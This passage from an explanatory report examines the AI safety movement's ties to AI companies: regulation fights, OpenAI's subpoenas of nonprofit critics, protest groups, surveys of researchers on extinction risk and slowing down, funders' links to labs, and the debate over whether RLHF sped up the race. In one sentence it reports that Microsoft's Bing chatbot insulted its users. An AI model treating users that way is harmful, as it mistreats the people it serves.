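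In 2026 OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, which requires independent audits. Two years earlier it had listed outside evaluations among its reasons for opposing SB 1047. The institute's graders criticised OpenAI for reversing its position on the Illinois legislation within a month, and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against what it calls burdensome regulation. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman helped to set up the fund with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and it has raised more than $125 million. OpenAI says the company doesn't pay for any such fund. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, Public First Action. By October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) were reporting in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the last quarter and that the pro-safety funds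 had become a major force in the midterm elections.

Anthropic therefore took the safety organisations' side on four of the five measures. A critic of the whole movement could see this as confirmation that Anthropic and the safety organisations are one camp. Another explanation is that regulation suits a company that is already ahead. The Associated Press reporter Garance Burke, in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, asked in September what firms stand to gain by calling for controls on their own technology. Arthur Mensch, who heads Mistral, says some large companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that lock out smaller competitors.

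The table doesn't fit Mensch's theory very well. Google and Meta are among the richest companies in the world and could easily afford the paperwork, so by his theory they should have been the keenest supporters of these laws, yet they or their trade groups opposed nearly all of them. Anthropic may still have mixed motives. It has said it would prefer a federal standard to a patchwork of state rules, and a federal standard could turn out weaker than California's. The safety organisations made only modest gains from the alliance, since a company can obey SB 53 and SB 315 and still train as fast as it likes.

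Congress has passed no binding law on frontier models. In October a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on AI risks and began setting up a system for reporting incidents. The November elections gave the Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The charity thinks that whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports to Congress and "kill switches" might get enough votes, but it is less hopeful about stronger measures.

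### OpenAI's restructuring and its demands on critics

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit arm that the nonprofit controlled. At the end of 2024 it proposed to end that control and become an ordinary public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public mission against profit. Former employees, academics and charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the change, and Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

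Critics thought the new plan gave back less than it seemed to. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarised their case. The nonprofit's board could still dismiss the company's directors, but the nonprofit would lose direct ownership and daily control, and would license the technology without owning it. In the letter the post discusses, OpenAI admitted that the nonprofit's oversight had put off investors.

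One of the most persistent critics was the Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was also its only employee. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that it had published "The OpenAI Files", a 50-page report on how the company had changed, and was behind an open letter on the restructuring with about 10,000 signatures. On 19 August 2025 a man came to Johnston's home with a subpoena from OpenAI for every text message and document about the restructuring, including what he had said to former employees and congressional offices.

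At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received such demands, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Encode got two, one for the organisation and one for its lawyer Nathan Calvin, according to Krietzberg's *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025). Calvin said a sheriff's deputy had come to his door while he and his wife were sitting down to dinner, and that OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53. He kept quiet until Newsom had signed the bill because he didn't want to distract from it. Zvi reprinted his account in *OpenAI #15* and called the affair "lawfare".

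Kwon replied that the subpoenas were part of the lawsuit with Musk. Encode had taken Musk's side in it early on, and OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were funding its critics. That was a fair question to ask about some of them, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed a lawyer's messages about a state bill on transparency. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't look good. Johnston answered that he had never taken money from Musk, and that he had described Musk's AI company as so badly run that OpenAI was "saintly in comparison".

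Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* reports Johnston's statement that insurers refused to cover the Midas Project after news coverage of the demands. Critics had risked almost nothing with earlier actions such as petitions and ratings, so a one-man charity that keeps operating without insurance gives stronger evidence of its commitment.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, shares all but one of its board members with the company. It does not have to spend a minimum share of its assets each year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. The critics had kept the nonprofit formally in control, but it is hard to see how it would restrain the company when nearly the same people sit on both boards.

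The claim that warnings merely serve the companies looks weakest here, because OpenAI subpoenaed seven groups and a company is unlikely to do that to its allies. But the campaign's demand assumed that OpenAI would build AGI, and asked that a charity bound to humanity's benefit control it. Many of the campaigners would presumably have preferred that nobody build AGI, but they could win this argument without saying so, and some of the subpoenaed groups, such as the San Francisco Foundation, had no particular view about AGI.

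### Protesters

PauseAI and StopAI want more than the policy organisations have proposed in bills. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in 2023. Its volunteers hold legal demonstrations outside AI companies and write to politicians. They want a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general systems until these can be built safely and under democratic control. StopAI, in San Francisco, wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and let the police arrest them.

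Encode needs legislators' cooperation, so it works on bills that can pass, and those bills don't restrict AI training. Protest groups can demand a halt because they aren't trying to get a particular clause through a committee this year. This limits their influence, since no legislature has come close to passing one. MIRI has tried to combine the two approaches, with a draft treaty and a blunt public message.

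StopAI is also the clearest case of opposition that doesn't fit the TESCREAL picture. Someone willing to go to jail for a permanent ban has rejected the longtermists' hope for the far future or never had it. PauseAI's conditions don't settle whether its members share that hope, since a member might want superintelligence in fifty years or might have chosen conditions she expects nobody to meet. Few of the protesters are safety researchers, however, so they are better evidence about the fear of extinction than about what those researchers believe.

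Policy work and protest have begun to share an audience. On 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares started trading, Zvi told his readers they could get involved by taking a job on a congressional staff or by joining that day's protest at Anthropic.

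## Surveys and interviews of researchers

Petitions, resignations and protests show only the views of people who chose to speak in public. They miss safety researchers who oppose the race privately and those who are happy for it to continue. Surveys and interviews reach some of these people, so they are the best available check on whether the public opponents are typical of safety researchers.

### Why people signed the pause letter

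In spring 2023, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26 per cent, and they interviewed 21 people. They wrote the paper for a course, without peer review, and they say the sample is tiny and biased.

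Hardly anyone had signed the letter in the hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of it but liked that technology leaders were saying AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but signed because the letter might have a public impact. Others wanted to push regulators to act, or to give the companies an excuse to be cautious.

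According to Struckman and Kupiec, a large majority of them didn't share the letter's emphasis on distant catastrophe either, and did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about". They don't give a number, but say a few had the letter's existential focus. One of the few was James Koppel, a software researcher, who thought nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4 and that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough to stop. Most of the others talked about jobs, and many about misinformation, fraud or the power of a few companies. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield was angry about the pay and treatment of outsourced content moderators, one of the issues Gebru and her colleagues criticised the letter for leaving out.

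These interviews support Gebru's suspicion, which dismayed her, that the Future of Life Institute had drawn in many people from outside its own circle. A signature on the pause letter therefore shows very little about whether someone hopes for a posthuman future. The interviews are weak evidence about safety researchers, because most of the named interviewees were professors of computing and other subjects, or people from the technology industry.

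### What machine-learning researchers expect

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned authors at the main AI conferences since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 replied, about 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 answers after removing people it had invited by mistake.

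The question on extinction has three versions, which AI Impacts set out in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), its paper on the 2023 round. Each participant sees one of them:

1. how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species";
2. how likely people's inability to control advanced AI is to cause it;
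3. how likely future AI advances are to cause it within the next 100 years.

On the first version, the median answer was 5 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024, and the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions in 2024, 51 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 round, held before ChatGPT was released, in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction. Half of the respondents in that round thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was probably wrong.

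Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is near the middle of his field, though he meant only the risk of extinction within a decade. Half of a broad sample of machine-learning researchers report fear at this level, so it isn't peculiar to one movement.

The same researchers disagree about whether AI progress should slow. AI Impacts asked which global pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5 to 9 per cent in a year. If similar people answered both questions, at least 17 per cent of respondents (51 minus 34) see a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe or worse and still don't favour a slower pace. They may expect AI to save many lives, or doubt that a slower pace would make it safer.

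Opinion may have shifted since. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the technology site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI in October 2026. Almost 40 per cent wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. Nearly two-thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, yet almost half expected AI's long-term effect to be good. A month later, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping. This may be the same survey, with those who wanted a complete stop added in. Either way, 103 people are too few to establish a trend.

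Most experts also worry about other risks before extinction. In the 2024 round, 83 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. According to Portfolio, only 3 per cent of the more than 4,000 AI researchers in a separate study named existential risk as their main worry when they could answer freely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, participants picked the three risks out of 24 that most worried them for the period from 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power. These answers are compatible with a 10 per cent estimate for extinction, since a person can take an unlikely disaster seriously and still worry more about a likely one.

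### Safety researchers and company staff

Surveys of machine-learning researchers reveal very little about safety researchers, because there are so few of them. Struckman and Kupiec quote a TIME estimate from early 2023 that between 80 and 120 people in the world worked full-time on alignment. Even if the field had grown fivefold by the end of 2024, to 600 people, and all of them were on AI Impacts' mailing list, they would have made up only 3 per cent of the people invited. The share who wanted a slower pace, 34 per cent, would therefore look much the same whether safety researchers all agreed or all disagreed.

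The two groups also seem to think differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who know least are the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to study them. In the second case, safety researchers would be a group that formed partly around a belief, as Torres thinks.

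The best survey of safety researchers themselves is from spring 2024. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research. The fuller version, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, adds about 250 effective altruists who don't work on technical alignment. The company recruited nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. The alignment researchers included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and METR. Most were under 30, and 18 per cent led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

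Roughly two-thirds of these researchers seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. They weren't a random sample, but if they had been, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, and it would be fairly safe to infer that most AI safety researchers agreed. "Pausing or slowing" also covers anything from a six-month delay to the worldwide halt proposed by MIRI.

| Study | Who answered | How they were found | Response rate | Views on slowing down |
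|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struckman and Kupiec, spring 2023 | 37 early signatories of the pause letter | Email | 26% | All thought AI was moving too fast; hardly any expected a pause |
| AE Studio, spring 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers | Forum posts | Unknown | About two-thirds for pausing or slowing |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors of AI papers | Email | 10% | 34% slower, 29% current pace, 34% faster |
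| Cybernews, in Playtech, October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | Online | Unknown | Almost 40% for slowing |

AE Studio also asked alignment researchers about work that might help the race. They generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities, and they didn't see alignment and capabilities work as mutually exclusive. They wrongly expected their colleagues to be stricter. AE Studio guesses that the researchers think capabilities are advancing so fast anyway that their own contribution hardly matters. Each of them may be right about that, but such reasoning lets a whole field help the race even though two-thirds of its members would like the race to slow. This is some evidence for the common-effect claim, but it shows only that researchers accept the risk of speeding AI up, not how much they speed it up.

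There is even less evidence on company staff. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. That could be because company researchers see more of the work, or because people who believe in explosive growth are keener to work at the companies.

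In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published 12 of 22 filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high". Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary.

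### How far the samples can mislead

Palisade says that it recruited interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams were overrepresented. It also says that it broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon. The interviews show that such views exist at the companies, but not how common they are.

A survey at Harvard shows how large this sort of distortion can get. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a public event there on AI and existential risk gave an average risk estimate of 50.5 per cent before it began, against 16.2 per cent among AI Impacts' respondents in 2023. The organisers had adapted their question from AI Impacts. The changed wording, the multiple-choice format and two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but people who go to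 an event about extinction are clearly not a representative sample of any wider group.

AI Impacts has a milder version of the same problem. Only a tenth of the people it invited replied, and 34 per cent of those who replied, or 3.4 per cent of everyone invited, said they wanted a slower pace. The share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 3.4 to 93.4 per cent, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. The real error is surely far smaller than that range allows, since most people ignore survey emails because they are busy. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts complains that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method.

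AI Impacts probably also reached too few people at the frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it recruits respondents. This gap matters more for this report because the dispute is about those people.

Survey answers also depend on how questions are worded. AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Nobody knows why the gap is so large, but it is a good reason not to read much into a difference of a few points between two surveys.

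AE Studio recruited on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, the main forums of rationalism and effective altruism, which are two of the seven movements in the TESCREAL acronym. Its survey will miss safety researchers who came to the subject through a machine-learning degree, so its sample probably contains a larger share of TESCREAL adherents than the field as a whole. If two-thirds of even this group want to pause or slow down, the claim that safety researchers want AGI soon is hard to defend. Forum users may be more worried than other safety researchers, but the result would still be evidence against the claim that the movements they belong to want AGI soon.

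### Surveys against the public record

Machine-learning researchers divide about evenly between wanting faster and slower AI development, so Bengio, Hinton and the other signatories who want a halt are not typical of the field. They are probably more typical of safety researchers, at least in wanting a slower race. Petitions put extinction first among AI risks, but most experts in surveys put it well down the list.

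The surveys also help explain why so few people resign. Many researchers seem to want a slowdown and to think, as Nanda does, that safety work inside or near the companies is compatible with wanting one. Someone with both beliefs can sign a petition and keep the job. It is still unknown how many people hold both beliefs, and the record of departures likewise lacks a total to compare the departures against.

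*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports Coxon's claim about what the people building AI fear. The claim covers thousands of people. Companies could test it in a week with an anonymous staff survey, but none seems to have published one.

### The question nobody has asked

No survey seems to have asked safety researchers whether they hold the beliefs in the TESCREAL bundle. Struckman and Kupiec's questionnaire covered AGI within a lifetime and whether AI would do more good than harm, but not digital people or the far future. AI Impacts asks about risks and dates. A survey of these beliefs is the evidence most needed to resolve the disagreement between Torres, who infers the field's beliefs from its famous writers, and Brennan, who answers that many members accept some of these ideas but reject the more extreme ones.

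The closest evidence is AE Studio's survey of effective altruists. Only about 25 per cent agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, although the group had predicted that more than 40 per cent would. They also rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than work on AI risk, but had expected the reverse. So even members overestimate how longtermist their movement is, presumably because its best-known figures and largest funders are. An outsider who reads mainly those figures could easily make the same mistake. But the respondents were explicitly not alignment researchers, who may well be more longtermist.

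A useful survey would put the test from the disputed quotations to a random sample of safety researchers, asking whether they would accept a permanent ban on superintelligence if people could still live long and healthy lives, and whether it would be a loss if digital successors replaced humanity and flourished. It would also have to ask company executives and ordinary machine-learning researchers. If all three groups gave similar answers, the beliefs might just be common in the technology industry, and would explain little about who builds AGI and who objects.

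## Money, careers and shared history linking researchers and companies

Several people who now warn about the AI companies once funded them, advised them or helped their founders find money. The payments are fairly easy to trace because grants, share purchases and company filings leave dated records. These records contain the best evidence for the claim that safety researchers and the companies share a common origin. By contrast, nobody has surveyed safety researchers about the far future.

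| Date | Payer | Recipient | Amount | In return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Peter Thiel | DeepMind | About $2.25 million | Shares |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | A seat on the board |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | Nothing recorded |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | Future of Life Institute | $665 million in cryptocurrency | Nothing; it was a gift |
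| May 2021 | Jaan Tallinn and others | Anthropic | $124 million | Shares |
| 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried | Anthropic | $500 million | Shares without votes |

### Yudkowsky, Thiel and the start of DeepMind

Around 2010, Thiel paid for an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Demis Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing for DeepMind. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reports that Hassabis knew Thiel loved chess and spent a year preparing a remark about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which he made at a party in Thiel's house. Thiel agreed to meet him and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day.

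*Thiel on AI & Racing with China* mentions that Thiel was also an early funder of MIRI. He was therefore supporting both Yudkowsky's institute and a company that set out to build AGI, though Yudkowsky still hoped at the time that someone would build a safe superintelligence. The Spectator reports that Altman called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman may have been half joking, as he was when he credited Yudkowsky with speeding up AGI. Whatever Altman meant, Yudkowsky, the best-known opponent of the race, helped one of its main competitors find its first funding.

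Thiel's and Yudkowsky's views have since diverged widely. *EA as Antichrist*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of Thiel's recent views, quotes him as saying that the Antichrist would probably appear as a great humanitarian and "an effective altruist". Thiel argues that the Antichrist promises peace and safety but creates a stagnant global state, and that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. Yudkowsky wants the world's governments to agree to stop AI development, which is close to what Thiel fears.

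Yudkowsky and Thiel shared a conference, a circle of friends and an interest in superintelligence, but this did not determine what either would want from governments fifteen years later. People with a shared history are somewhat more likely to hold the same premises, since they probably read the same books and argued with the same people. That history is much weaker evidence that they share aims, because aims also depend on how dangerous each person thinks AI is and whom they trust with it, and this circle disagreed on both questions.

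### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, formed a closer tie with OpenAI through a grant, which it explained in *OpenAI General Support* (2017). OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join its board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so the money bought no shares.

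Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of funding OpenAI to come from the partnership, and less from how OpenAI used the money. It wanted to be close to the few organisations explicitly trying to build "transformative AI" and already advancing the state of the art. It thought that if such AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also expected AI progress to be good for society overall. One of the biggest funders of AI safety was thus willing to help a company build more powerful AI to influence how it did so. This isn't the same as wanting AGI soon, though the two would have looked much the same to OpenAI's researchers.

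The same announcement disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later founded Anthropic with other departing OpenAI staff. Christiano served for a time on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. Critics could cite the disclosure as evidence that funders, researchers and executives belonged to one small social world.

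Open Philanthropy funded both OpenAI and MIRI in the same year. MIRI's grant came seven months after OpenAI's and was an eighth the size. MIRI now campaigns to shut down the kind of work OpenAI does.

Some people in the movement objected straight away. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI didn't much need the money, so it must have been getting something else, which he thought was recognition as an AI safety venture.

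It's hard to tell what Open Philanthropy gained from its deal with OpenAI. In the discussion of *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a commenter writes that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged other leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to prove any one director changed anything. People from this circle did once use their power against the company's leader. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021 and voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, though he was back within five days.

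### An Anthropic investor who signed the pause letter

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, has closer ties to both AI safety researchers and AI companies than almost anyone. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) traces his concern about AI to a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in March 2009. He later met Dario Amodei through MIRI. Tallinn joined DeepMind's board, and his investment fund came to own about 1 per cent of the company.

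Tallinn then led Anthropic's first funding round. MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021) lists Moskovitz among the other investors, along with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. In the announcement, Amodei said that Anthropic would do research to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them, so investors would have known they weren't funding a pure safety institute.

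Tallinn told Semafor that he had been ambivalent about Anthropic. He liked having a company focused on safety, but he saw it as "proliferation", because one more competitor might speed up development. His general strategy was to "displace money that doesn't care". Instead of taking a seat on Anthropic's board, he argued for appointing Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who by then worked at Open Philanthropy.

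Tallinn was also a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a speaker profile from a Singapore conference on AI, lists him as a board member of the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. An early shareholder in Anthropic therefore had a leading role in the organisations behind both of the big open letters of 2023. Anyone who suspects that the companies and their critics are one network can point to this documented connection.

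Tallinn signed the pause letter and was disappointed that Anthropic didn't. Jack Clark explained that the company has a policy of not signing petitions, but this evidently didn't apply to individuals, since Amodei signed the extinction statement a month later. "Plan A failed," Tallinn said of his attempt to steer the companies by investing in them. He called Anthropic more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that it or anyone else should be building frontier models. On the podcast Manifold he called frontier experiments "completely reckless". He wanted governments to cap the computing power that companies can use for training.

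His signature seems to go against his financial interests, but perhaps not by much. In March 2023 Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and a ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have given it time to catch up. A permanent cap on computing power would cost an Anthropic shareholder far more, so his support for one is better evidence that he is sincere. In a later Manifold interview he described a future in which AI can build its own infrastructure and no longer needs people, which he called very negative and compared to what humans have done to other species. These remarks don't show whether he shares the premises Torres describes, because a transhumanist who feared uncontrolled AI would say the same.

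Other members of the safety community have asked him why he invests in something he thinks is so dangerous. He gives three reasons. Well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so his refusal wouldn't have stopped them. He can give away more when his investments do well. And the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should rise the most. The third is a hedge, and it works for any single investor too small to affect the race.

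But Tallinn isn't the only one reasoning this way. If every worried investor buys shares because one refusal makes no difference, together they fund a lot of AI development, and he has acknowledged that the criticism is fair on this point. Wei Dai, a computer engineer well known in the same circles for his writing on decision theory, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans and thought owning a stake would bias him in its favour.

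### Bankman-Fried's half a billion

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and for a while effective altruism's most famous donor, bought his Anthropic shares a year after Tallinn did. At the Truthdig event in 2023, Gebru said that Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from TESCREAL billionaires and that most of its money had come from him. She was right about the first two funding rounds, in which he supplied $500 million of about $704 million, or 71 per cent. But her claim was out of date by the time she spoke, because Google had invested $300 million, which alone reduced his share to about half, and another round that May reduced it further.

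FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. In 2024 the company's bankruptcy administrators sold the Anthropic stake for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. His money helped Anthropic grow when few others would have offered as much, but his shares never carried a vote, and effective altruists lost any claim on the profits.

### Musk's signature and the birth of xAI

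Gebru's best-known example of alarm as a struggle for control is Musk. At the Truthdig event she said twice that he had signed the pause letter and announced his own AI company the next day. The dates are these:

- 9 March 2023: X.AI Corp. files its articles of incorporation in Nevada, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), from the state's business portal.
- 22 March: the date on the pause letter.
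- 28 March: the letter becomes public, with Musk's name on it.
- 14 April: journalists find the filing.
- 12 July: Musk launches xAI publicly.

So the announcement came three and a half months after the letter, not the "next day" as Gebru says. But the filing supports her suspicion better than her own version does, because it shows that Musk had already owned an AI company for nineteen days when the letter came out. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reports that he was its only director and that it had authorised the sale of 100 million shares. Musk asked his competitors to stop while he was preparing to start and didn't tell the public, which goes beyond the inconsistency of signing a letter and later changing his mind. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*, an AFP report from that April, noted the same order of events.

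A defender could say that a company with no model had nothing to pause, or that Musk wanted a place in the race in case the letter failed. The second excuse would make his company a hedge, like Tallinn's investments, though those were public.

What Musk did shows very little about the other signatories. He was one of more than 31,000, and hardly any of the others had the means to found a frontier company. Few would have had his billions of dollars or his old quarrel with OpenAI. His motives matter more for the institute that wrote the letter, because his foundation was one of its major donors. But the institute has since called for a prohibition on superintelligence and given xAI an F, which suggests that it isn't serving his interests.

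Gebru's idea applies better to people with the means to act on it. Musk, Amodei and Sutskever each worried about the company leading at the time, then started another. Hinton, Russell and Kokotajlo worried just as publicly but did not respond by starting a company.

### The case that safety work speeds up the race

The ties between researchers and companies make the common-effect claim more plausible. Put together from its several versions, the argument runs as follows:

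1. Warnings that AI could end the world tell investors, engineers and governments how powerful it is.
2. Safety researchers who work for a company, or give it money, make it look responsible.
3. Some of their techniques make models pleasant and reliable enough to sell.
4. So the race is faster, with more competitors and more money, than it would have been without a safety movement.

The evidence for the first step is mostly old. In 2010 few investors took AGI seriously, and a conference organised by a man who did was a good place for Hassabis to look for money. The field was so small that a warning from a stranger could make a real difference to it. OpenAI and Anthropic now earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and their customers can see what the models do, so another speech by Yudkowsky probably sells few subscriptions. Warnings may still encourage governments to race, since a politician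 who learns that AI could decide the balance of power might want their own country to develop it first.

At the Truthdig event, Gebru mainly criticized the companies' own warnings. She pointed out that OpenAI publicized the power of its systems but quietly withdrew a tool for detecting AI-written text that didn't work well. She also said that OpenAI told Congress AI needed regulation, then suggested it might leave the EU when the EU regulated it. Both criticisms of OpenAI are fair, but they don't address warnings from people who have no product to sell and are asking for a ban.

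Hoffman's complaint about the OpenAI grant has held up reasonably well on the second step. Even Tallinn thinks it plausible, though unclear, that being able to point to investors who cared about safety helped Anthropic find its first recruits. But a company can race without looking responsible. xAI came near the bottom of the Future of Life Institute's ratings and still became one of the four American giants. People can also withdraw the credibility they give a company, as Leike did when he left OpenAI and attacked it. A safety researcher's reputation probably matters most with legislators and with idealistic engineers who would otherwise refuse to work on AI.

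The third step concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that helped to turn language models into assistants. Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI worked it out in 2017 with Leike and Legg at DeepMind. A person looks at two of the model's answers, A and B, and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score r such that

probability that people prefer A = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

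If both answers have the same score, the formula predicts a 50–50 split. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that about 73 per cent of people will prefer A. The developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly. Christiano saw this as a first step towards making AI do what people want. But the formula contains only people's preferences, so it works just as well for making a chatbot polite and useful, which helps companies sell it.

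*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano's defence of that work, published soon after ChatGPT's release, led to an unusually concrete argument about how much harm RLHF had done. A critic wrote in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal and that training on good sample conversations would have worked nearly as well. He added that the public would have found out fairly soon what these models could do.

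Christiano accepted that $10 billion might be 2 to 5 per cent of a year's investment in AI, and estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT. The critic thought the money was more closely aimed at AGI than most AI spending and estimated eight to sixteen weeks. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so RLHF's share would be at least four to eight weeks. These were guesses in a comment thread, but both people had thought about the question for years, and even the higher estimate amounts to a few months.

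The critic also worried that more companies would join in, and that fear looks better founded today than it did then. The critic's best evidence came slightly later, from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted its users. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, though this was an outsider's guess, and the critic concluded that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product.

Christiano also argued that if he hadn't developed the technique for language models, John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have developed it or something as good. The critic answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have been persuaded not to. This is a good objection, because the fact that another safety researcher would have done the same work doesn't show that safety researchers made no difference.

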